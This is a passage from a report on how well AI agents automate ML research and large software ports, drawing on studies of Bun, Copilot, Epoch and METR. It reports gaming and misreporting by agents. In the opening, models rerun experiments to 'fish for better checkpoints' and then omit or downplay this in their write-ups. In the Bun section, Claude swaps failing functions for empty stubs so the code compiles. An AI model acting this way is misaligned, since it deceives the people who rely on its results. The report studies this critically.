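Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck. The models' transcripts show that they understood this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left out its own. A lab that used such reports would have to check every result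 by hand, which would take up some of the time the agents saved.

Better rules can prevent this particular trick. In the speedrun, earlier agents had exploited the statistical test by varying the number of runs. Prime Intellect required agents to support each claimed record with eight training runs using fixed random seeds, and a program the agents could not change checked the average. Under these rules, hundreds of automated audits found no cheating.

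Newer models did better on Epoch's task, but mostly because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, and did not cite a source for its method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them. This limits what the good results on specified experiments show, because running a paper's own code is much easier than turning its description into a working method. An agent working from a description must choose many details, and when the method fails, it can't easily tell whether the cause is a bad choice or a bad idea.

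The supervision project looks like stronger evidence of invention, because its agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% of the gap. Both tasks gave the agents a score to improve, so scoring can't explain the difference in results. The starting points can explain some of it, because two people had recovered only 23% of the supervision gap in a week, leaving plenty of room for improvement, while Epoch asked its agents to improve on a strong baseline. The SDPO test also covers only one innovation, and a different one might have given a different result.

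According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Epoch may have underestimated the company's best models. Fable 5 still won the speedrun by a wide margin, so the restrictions left it very capable of optimization.

Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) reports benchmark results consistent with Epoch's test. Five models had 12 hours and powerful GPUs for each of 25 machine-learning research problems. They had to develop their own experiments and ways of measuring success, and all five fell short of the target.

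### Judging what is worth doing

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. The agent working on tabular data tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, using small or artificial tests. It spent its remaining 110 hours arguing that no signal inside the model would work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

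The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the AI reviewers mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents responded to both by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, yet neither agent started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

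The team found nearly all the same problems when it repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, by using up its $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a real-world dataset for its main experiments, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own solutions. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that the team's two senior members are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI. They tried to offset this by recruiting collaborators with different expectations, who gave a median 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a weak accept. The papers scored so far below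 a weak accept that a somewhat kinder reviewer probably would not have changed the outcome. But the study can't show how often agents would succeed on less ambitious questions.

#### Choosing the next step

A small decision within a project is easier to test than a whole paper. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real coding sessions when a researcher took a detour, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. Claude models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, with access to the rest of the session, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and, five months later, Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

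These moments favor the models, because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher's choice was known to have gone badly. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the best model wins 64% of the time in the first kind of moment and 20% in the second, with no ties, then more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be bad for the model to win overall, and few researchers choose badly that often. The models could still be useful as advisers if people can recognize their good suggestions.

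The rise from 51% to 64% is a sign of progress, though with 129 moments each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may overlook the same problems as the models it judged.

#### Choosing between proposals

There is less sign of progress on the larger judgment of which project to start. In the TASTE test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), models chose one AI safety proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

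With so few pairs, a model guessing at random could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the November results don't show that models got worse. But they suggest that the rapid gains on optimization tasks have not carried over to this kind of choice. The human figure is only 77% because the experts disagree with each other. A model's choice could also, in principle, have merit that the experts miss.

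METR found a similar weakness with a task from its own work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update to METR's tests of AI capabilities, which now include more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new evaluations of AI models, and that METR's staff judged none of the AI designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

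Epoch's test of AI on its own work covers a wider range of jobs, from data analysis and graphic design to planning research. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, where 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

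By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. Epoch reported that none of the six models it tested met its standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, much as Kirgis and colleagues had observed. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve that output without outside help.

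### Karpathy's objection: is research code harder?

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy argued, more or less, that AI would automate production software before research code, even though research code has to meet fewer demands. He had just written nanochat, a compact program that trains a small chatbot from scratch, and coding agents had been of little help with its core. They did well on boilerplate, the standard code that many programs share, but his program was unusual and he had arranged it very precisely.

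Karpathy had written his own routine for keeping several GPUs synchronized, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added error handling that he didn't want, as if they were building a production system. He concluded that models are weak at writing code nobody has written before, and AI research depends on such code. On his account, research code can be harder for models than production code, even though nobody else has to rely on it.

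In January 2026 Karpathy wrote on X that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. He still complained that agents made wrong assumptions without checking them and wrote overcomplicated code. Later in 2026 he released Autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model and tests each change against a fixed measure. Agents had mishandled much the same kind of code a few months earlier, but here a program could judge each attempt.

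The 2026 experiments support only part of his objection. Agents can clearly do more than boilerplate now. They rewrote custom optimizer code for days in the speedrun, and they built all the software their experiments needed in the shadow evaluations (the tests by Kirgis and colleagues on unpublished papers). However, the nanoGPT speedrun is public, so models may have seen many of its tricks in training, and its code is less novel than nanochat's was in 2025.

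Epoch's results support Karpathy's view more strongly. Agents did not invent a technique as good as SDPO, and even models that knew about SDPO failed to reproduce its full benefit. On Karpathy's view, the method was still too unfamiliar to them. The models may also have written adequate code but tuned or tested it badly, since bad code, tuning or testing could each lead to a disappointing training score.

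The usual claim also has support, since the agents' messy folders and leaked token did not ruin their experiments, while similar faults in a live service could have been serious. Yet a similar agent setup had already built and shipped an iPhone app in an earlier experiment, and both research papers failed. Although the app was a product for outside users, it was a more familiar problem than the research questions, and it was clearer when the work was finished.

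The two claims are therefore about different properties of code. Production software usually has to meet higher standards, while research code is more likely to be unfamiliar. A script that reruns a known experiment is easy in both respects, which is consistent with the CORE-Bench scores. A new training method may need only a few hundred lines of code that one person will ever run. But an agent can introduce a bug, get a poor score as a result and discard a good idea, as Grok 4.5 did twice in the speedrun.

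## What production software have AI agents built?

AI agents have translated large production programs into other languages, repaired a live service, proved security properties of existing libraries, and written all the code for at least one new commercial product. The agents wrote most or all of the new code in each case. The projects differ more in what the agents started with, what people still had to decide, and how people knew that the result worked.

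### Bun: from Zig to Rust in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. It gets over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a programming language in which programmers decide when to free memory. Bun leaked memory and crashed because its code sometimes freed memory twice, too early or never. Rust, another fast language, frees most memory automatically. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects most code that would misuse memory.

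In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun into Rust in eleven days in May 2026. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He wanted a mechanical port, with new code that behaved and looked like the old code, so almost every design decision had already been made.

The agents started from 1,448 Zig files, Bun's test suite and two documents. Sumner talked with Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. For the second document, agents traced every field of every data structure to work out how long its memory had to stay valid. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

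Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote the Rust version of a file, two others looked for bugs in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewers found that it would free the same memory twice. Rust would free it immediately, and a library that had been passed the memory would free it again a moment later.

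Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching the agents. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the main run, the agents began interfering with each other's unfinished work, so he banned most commands of Git, the tool that records changes. Later he told Claude to make every part of the program compile, and it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do the functions' work. Sumner had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

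The agents used compiler errors and test failures to find what remained to be done. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through partly while the team slept, according to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The tests were a stronger check, because code can compile and still do the wrong thing. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux the suite has about 60,000 tests, which make almost 1.4 million comparisons. In the first continuous integration run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, after checking that the agents had not skipped any.

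The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He also says the team would never have spent a year that way, so without AI it would have skipped the port rather than paid three engineers to do it.

#### What the tests missed

Bun's Rust version was merged in eleven days but took longer to release. Claude Code switched to it on June 17, almost five weeks after the merge, and on July 8 Bun's other users could still get it only as a preview. By then Sumner had counted 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and the team had fixed them all.

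Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, programmers use assertions to check that something is true while a program runs. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent that Claude chose is removed from the version users get. One assertion in Bun contained code needed by a feature that reloads web pages during development, so the feature broke for users but not for developers running the debug version. In another case, an agent left in a placeholder that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

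The port also fixed 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. The memory used to build the same project 2,000 times in one process fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB, partly because of work done after the merge. The team also set up fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to find ones that break it. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

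### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub ported the runtime of its Copilot agent, the software that manages sessions, tools and calls to AI models, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The port took about 14.5 weeks, with AI costs of roughly $120,000, according to Jovanović (2026), *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Toub, the engineer who led the work, thinks a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*).

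Sumner replaced all of Bun at once to avoid writing temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub chose to use such code when it moved the Copilot runtime to Rust. It made the change piece by piece over 128 pull requests, using an interface that lets Rust and JavaScript code call each other (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). It kept releasing new versions throughout, which mattered more in GitHub's three-month project than it would have in Bun's eleven-day one. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also moved another product's runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using it (Jaloza, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, 2026).

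GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new runtime. No one read all 800,000 lines. If all the code arrived through the 128 pull requests, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, too many to check line by line. GitHub therefore relied heavily on automated tests.

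In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast when it ran as a separate process, and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside the program using it, a mode that is still optional. These speedups show that the port was worthwhile, but the benchmarks don't measure how many bugs it introduced.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of complete rewrites, which programmers used to regard as a classic mistake. Shopify, for instance, is replacing the shared code for its mobile apps with separate iPhone and Android versions, which means maintaining two codebases.

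### Smaller ports and how exact the check was

When a port should produce the same output as the original program, comparing their outputs can be a stricter check than running a test suite. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used Claude Code and Codex to port parts of a JavaScript engine from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust. He required the two versions' output to match byte for byte, and reported no regressions. The port took about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts, so he directed the agents much more closely than Sumner did. It was also much smaller than Bun, so the exact check is only one possible reason for the better result.

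Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, was even cheaper. One engineer spent about a week and $1,100 on it, according to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*. The rebuild covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers to programmers, and a US government website was already using it when Cloudflare announced it. Cloudflare named four preconditions, including a well-specified target, and said the method would work much less well if any one were missing.

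People may still need to read AI-written code even when they have an old program to compare it with. In *I Shipped Rust. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou describes porting the command-line tool of Mergify, a software company, to Rust one command at a time. He couldn't write Rust, and the model wrote most of the new code. The old code defined correct behavior, but reviewing the new code still took a month.

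### Repairing and verifying existing software

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. Anthropic reports that the engineer who oversaw the work estimated a person would have needed four years to do it. That is a little over one working day per fix, which is plausible for someone learning unfamiliar code. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that nobody would have done without AI, so they didn't save anyone four years of work.

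The number of errors in the live service provided an automatic check, and a thousandfold drop is too large to be chance. But the error count falls whether a fix removes a fault or only stops the program from reporting it, so someone has to read at least some of the fixes to tell which happened.

A mathematical proof can be more conclusive. Formal verification means stating precisely what a program must or must not do, then proving that it complies. A simple, trusted program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, because code can't be proved to have a property that a bug violates. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*,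 Anthropic's account of the project, notes that verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. However, the seL4 proof covers the kernel's entire specification, which is far more than a single security property.

A proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs at once, even when there are too many to test. An eight-byte input has $2^{64}$ possible values, about 18 billion billion, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. The 100 billion runs of Bun's fuzzer would cover about one in 180 million of them.

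Each proof still has strict limits. For example, one set of proofs for a RISC-V library shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs don't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or uses of the library that the test programs leave out, and they don't show that the library computes the right answer. A similar proof for the code that reads ChatGPT ratings would rule out some crashes and break-ins, but the code could still attach every rating to the wrong conversation.

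### OpenAI's advertising system

Unlike the projects so far, which all began with existing software, OpenAI's advertising system for ChatGPT had no previous version to copy. Codex agents built it with no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026). Brian Yang, an engineer on the project, described the system in a November 2026 conference talk whose title calls it a $100 million product built in six weeks.

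According to the talk's abstract on QCon San Francisco's page *Brian Yang*, OpenAI's agents "execute, verify, and retry", while people are responsible for intent, architecture, constraints and release decisions. An advertising system has to choose ads, show them, count responses and bill advertisers. Under this division, people would decide which ads may appear and what data the system may use, and agents would write the code and retry until the checks passed. The abstract gives no cost, team size or defect rate.

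Yang described three safeguards. Layered testing runs several kinds of tests on each change, so one test may catch a bug that another misses. Sandboxes isolate agents so that their mistakes cannot reach real users or data. Engineers reviewed pull requests in batches, so agents could keep working without waiting for approval of each change.

OpenAI also automates part of the review. Every pull request at the company goes through an AI security scan that can block merging, according to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*, a Chinese report on an interview with Codex lead Tibo Sottiaux. Sottiaux considers AI "superhuman" at finding bugs and security flaws in code review, though he has an interest in promoting such tools. He thinks people should focus on whether a change is worth making.

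Yang also reported failures, including unsafe actions by agents and "slop", meaning poor or needlessly bulky code. Sandboxes can contain unsafe actions. Slop is harder to catch automatically, because code can pass every test and still be difficult to change later. In *Prompt to Prod*, Swerdlow explains that Roblox, a gaming company, tries to prevent slop by giving agents examples of past code reviews, which contain standards that engineers may never have written down. Yang recommended adopting agents gradually.

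### Features the Claude Code team withdrew

The Claude Code team is developing a new product and relies more on trying things out than on specifying them in advance. In his late 2025 talk *Engineering at AI Speed*, Wolff says the team wrote 90% of its production code with its own tool. Decisions about architecture replaced writing code as the bottleneck. He told three stories to show why developers should use their own product every day and quickly withdraw features that turn out badly.

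This strategy is attractive when code is quick to write. If a feature takes an afternoon to build, a team loses little by releasing it, watching what happens and removing it if necessary. The team learns from its own use and its users' reactions whether the feature was a good idea, which no test written beforehand could show. But the team can only fix problems it notices, and employees' daily use did not quickly reveal the bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning. Teams that build advertising systems have less freedom to experiment, because withdrawing a faulty feature doesn't undo wrong charges to advertisers.

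### Does an automatic check explain the difference?

| Project | Starting point | Main way of checking | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Complete Zig program | Existing tests and the Rust compiler | Faults that occur only in release versions or large projects |
| Copilot runtime | Complete TypeScript program | Automated tests and human review | Faults in code nobody read or tested |
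| API fixes | Live service with known errors | Error rate | Fixes that hide errors |
| 123 libraries | Existing code | Proof checker | Anything outside the proved property |
| ChatGPT ads | No earlier version | Layered tests and human review | Poor structure, wrong goals |
| Claude Code | Existing product, new features | Daily use, tests | Slow or subtle damage |

These projects mostly support the idea that automation goes furthest where the result can be checked against an old program, a test suite or a formal specification. Sumner names only two big decisions in the port, whether to replace everything at once and how closely to imitate the old code, and calls everything else tactics. At OpenAI, people remained responsible for intent, architecture and constraints. The Bun port inherited most of these from the Zig program.

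The advertising system shows that agents can write all of a product's code without an old program to copy. OpenAI's engineers provided other checks, and the agents retried until their work passed. But someone first had to decide what the product should do, since tests can only check code against decisions already made. So the agents wrote all the code, as they did for Bun, but did a smaller share of the engineering.

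Familiarity with this kind of product may also have helped. Yang had worked on search, ranking and advertising at several companies with online advertising systems. Companies have built such systems for many years, so the models' training data probably included many similar designs. This fits Karpathy's view that agents are weakest at code nobody has written before, and it makes the advertising system an easier test than a product with a new design would be.

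The comparison is limited because the projects also differ in their models, budgets and engineers. Nobody has had agents build the same product with and without a good test suite. The Bun port itself provides better evidence. The agents could run for hours unsupervised while they had compiler errors and failing tests to work through, and the regressions that reached users were ones the test suite had not caught. Gergely concludes that such a port needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks Fable is best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions".

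Tests alone don't guarantee that agents' changes are acceptable. In an experiment that began in May 2025, Microsoft merged 535 (61%) of the 878 pull requests that a Copilot agent submitted to the heavily scrutinized core of .NET, its programming platform. The agent used much older models than Sumner did.

Creating a good check can also take far longer than the work it makes possible. Sumner began Bun in 2021, and its developers built up the program and its tests over the next five years. The port's eleven days and $165,000 don't include that earlier work. A company porting a program with few tests would have to write the tests first or have people compare the two versions by hand.

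### Who reports the results

Most of these accounts come from people with a reason to present AI favorably. OpenAI sells Codex, GitHub sells Copilot, and Anthropic sells the model that its employee Sumner used. Companies are also more likely to describe a successful rewrite than an abandoned one, so these projects show what agents can do in good conditions but not how often they succeed.

Bun has the best outside evidence because its code is public. kiriz, in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, counted 6,755 recorded changes in the project's history, close to Sumner's figure of 6,778. Willison found a version of Bun that was not yet generally released in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code users were already running the port. A developer at Prisma, a database company, tested the Rust version on memory leaks and connection failures that had affected the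 company's service, and said it handled them perfectly. Sumner chose to publish that comment, so it is weaker evidence than an independent survey of users.

His count of 19 regressions is best read as a minimum, because he made it eight weeks after merging, before the general release. Some of the faults appeared only in unusual conditions, such as a project with hundreds of thousands of long file names, and more users would encounter more such conditions. Comparable evidence for the advertising system would be a count of billing errors, privacy faults and outages over its first year, but in November 2026 it was too early to have one.

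## How much more software do companies ship with AI?

Companies that adopt coding agents submit more code, with estimates ranging from about 20% more to twice as much. The largest study that also counted finished work found that it increased much less, and possibly not at all. This is partly because people still review much of the code, and they aren't much faster at it than before.

### A trial that developers did not want to join

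METR (2026) estimates that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19% in its early-2025 trial, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. That result is now mostly outdated because the developers used much weaker tools than today's agents.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. As before, developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. By February 2026 METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to refuse. Among the developers it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.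 One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

Leaving even one such task out of a trial can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If she leaves out the long task, the measured saving is 10%.

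The time records were also poor, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited and found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the quality of the work differed between the two groups of tasks.

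In the raw data, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates were likely a lower bound. But it considered the data only very weak evidence of how large the improvement was.

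METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same task, like its later experiment with the fine-tuning script. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers then couldn't hold back individual tasks, but those who most dislike working without AI would be even less likely to sign up. Trials of individual tasks also can't measure what happens when a whole company produces more code, so researchers have turned to company records.

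### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company encouraged experimentation and paid for AI coding tools without a spending limit, so the paper treats the company's results as an upper bound for the industry. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

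He and his colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer first used AI, then removed the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a 30% rise, while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.3 divided by 1.1, or 1.18, an increase of about 18%. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters already submitted far more pull requests before they had the tools.

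The colleagues' 10% reflects whatever affected everyone, such as pressure from the new target. The method assumes that, without AI, the developer's output would have changed by the same percentage as her colleagues'. Adopters' output was not already rising in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption. The assumption would still fail if people also began working longer hours for some other reason in the month they started using AI.

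| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| When a developer first used AI | 12% more |
| With the AI use developers had accumulated by April 2026 | 1.46 times as many |
| Whole company, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 times as many |

The company therefore roughly reached its target after ten months, but with their method, He and colleagues can attribute only part of the increase to AI. The rest came in early 2026, when output rose for everyone at once. Better models and automated reviewers may have caused this shared increase, or something unrelated to AI may have. They estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by about 1.5 if it caused none of the shared increase, and by 2.09 if it caused all of it.

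Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These methods compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, and few of them were left by 2026. About a third of the developers the study counted as never having used AI had submitted at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-written. Their gains from AI would raise the comparison group's productivity and make the effect of AI look smaller.

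How much developers used AI predicted their gains better than how long they had been using it. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. This doesn't prove that light users could triple their output by using AI more, because developers who get a lot done have more reason to use the tools.

#### Did the developers game the target?

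Pull requests rose 1.8-fold, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests for new features rose 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, so the increase was not just routine work. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely, but they don't show that the extra code was useful. AI tends to write wordier code, which could account for some of the extra lines. He et al. also could not tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or ones AI had just introduced.

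The company's spending on Claude Code per pull request also rose more than tenfold in nine months. It spent $42 per developer in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026, when the average developer submitted about 44 pull requests. That is roughly $19 per pull request, which is still little compared with an engineer's salary.

#### Old code and new code

The gain was much larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separately stored codebases) created since 2022. In older ones, which date back as far as 2012, the estimated gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages and tools, so He and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of age from that of technology.

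Age is a plausible cause, though. The older the code, the more undocumented behavior others rely on (Hyrum's Law), and an agent can't learn about that from the code alone. The first METR trial, in which AI slowed people down, also took place in mature codebases. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a company's total gain will depend on how much of its work is in old systems. AI would help more with research code, because people often write it from scratch and abandon it before it gets old.

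### Three times the pull requests, half again as many reviewers

By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

Reviewers coped mostly by looking less closely or not at all. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. About half of all pull requests got a human approval without a comment, the same share as before, but the total number of pull requests had tripled.

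Multiplying those shares by the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, hardly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period. So each person's capacity for careful review barely changed while the amount of code to review tripled.

Review also became slower. For the same author, month and size of change, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues suspect that the delay came more from waiting for reviewers than from fixing the code. Company-wide delays grew through 2025 and then shrank, but only because more changes skipped careful review. Among changes with a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start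 to finish in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the rise.

The lighter review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. The number of reverted changes per developer still rose about 1.4-fold because developers merged more pull requests, and someone had to notice and undo each one. Revert counts also don't include slower damage, such as code that works but is hard to modify later, and the study had no data on incidents.

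### More code, but little more finished software

Users benefit from a pull request only when the feature or repair it contributes to reaches them, and one feature may take a single pull request or fifty. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows work through to finished tasks at 718 firms. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and include about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and calendar meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026.

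Chen and Stratton also used a difference-in-differences design, but they compared firms instead of individual developers, setting those that had adopted a tool against those that had not yet done so. When a firm adopted a tool depended partly on how long its pilots and its security and legal approvals took, which probably has little to do with how fast the firm was growing. The study covers both coding agents and coding assistants, which only suggest code as a person types or answer questions in a chat window.

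| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (not significant) | 30% more |
| Commits (saved changes) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more (not significant) | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and projects | Slightly more (not significant) | Slightly more (not significant) |

Chen and Stratton measured finished work through Jira, a program in which teams record their tasks as "issues". An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use, and an "epic", which is a group of issues, counts once a whole project or feature is complete. After firms adopted agents, they may have finished slightly more work, but the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. If the 30% increase in code is accurate, finished work grew at most two-fifths as much as code did.

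If firms used AI to take on bigger issues, a count of issues would understate their progress. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change. Their count could still miss improvements that nobody recorded in Jira, such as small repairs an engineer had an agent make while working on something else.

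Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment after firms adopted coding agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but their estimate for engineers is much less precise and allows for a fall of up to 13.8%.

These effects are smaller than those at the company that set out to double its output, partly because the two studies measured different things. Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely opened the tool. The other company pushed everyone to use AI and had many new repositories. Its pull requests doubled, but nobody measured how many more features its customers received. The two results are compatible if much of the extra code never became extra features.

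Chen and Stratton attribute the incomplete gain from agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In their model of software production, AI changes both the amount and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. More code lengthens the queue, and lower-quality code takes more work to review, so the same reviewers can approve less. The evidence on quality is mixed, because He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision at their company.

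### A pipeline with three reviewers

Suppose a team has ten developers who each write one pull request a day, and three senior engineers who review the pull requests. Each review takes two hours, so the three reviewers can handle twelve pull requests in an eight-hour day. The team ships ten a day because the developers write only ten.

Coding agents then make the developers five times as fast, and they submit 50 pull requests a day. The reviewers can still handle only 12, so the team ships 12 a day, 20% more than before. The backlog grows by 38 a day and reaches 760 after four working weeks. The reviewers would need more than 12 weeks to clear it, even if the developers wrote nothing new.

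If AI-written changes also take 20% longer to review, each review takes 2.4 hours. The reviewers then finish only ten a day, so the team ships the same number of changes as it did before it had AI.

The number of pull requests the team ships each day, $Q$, is the smaller of what the developers write and what can get through review:

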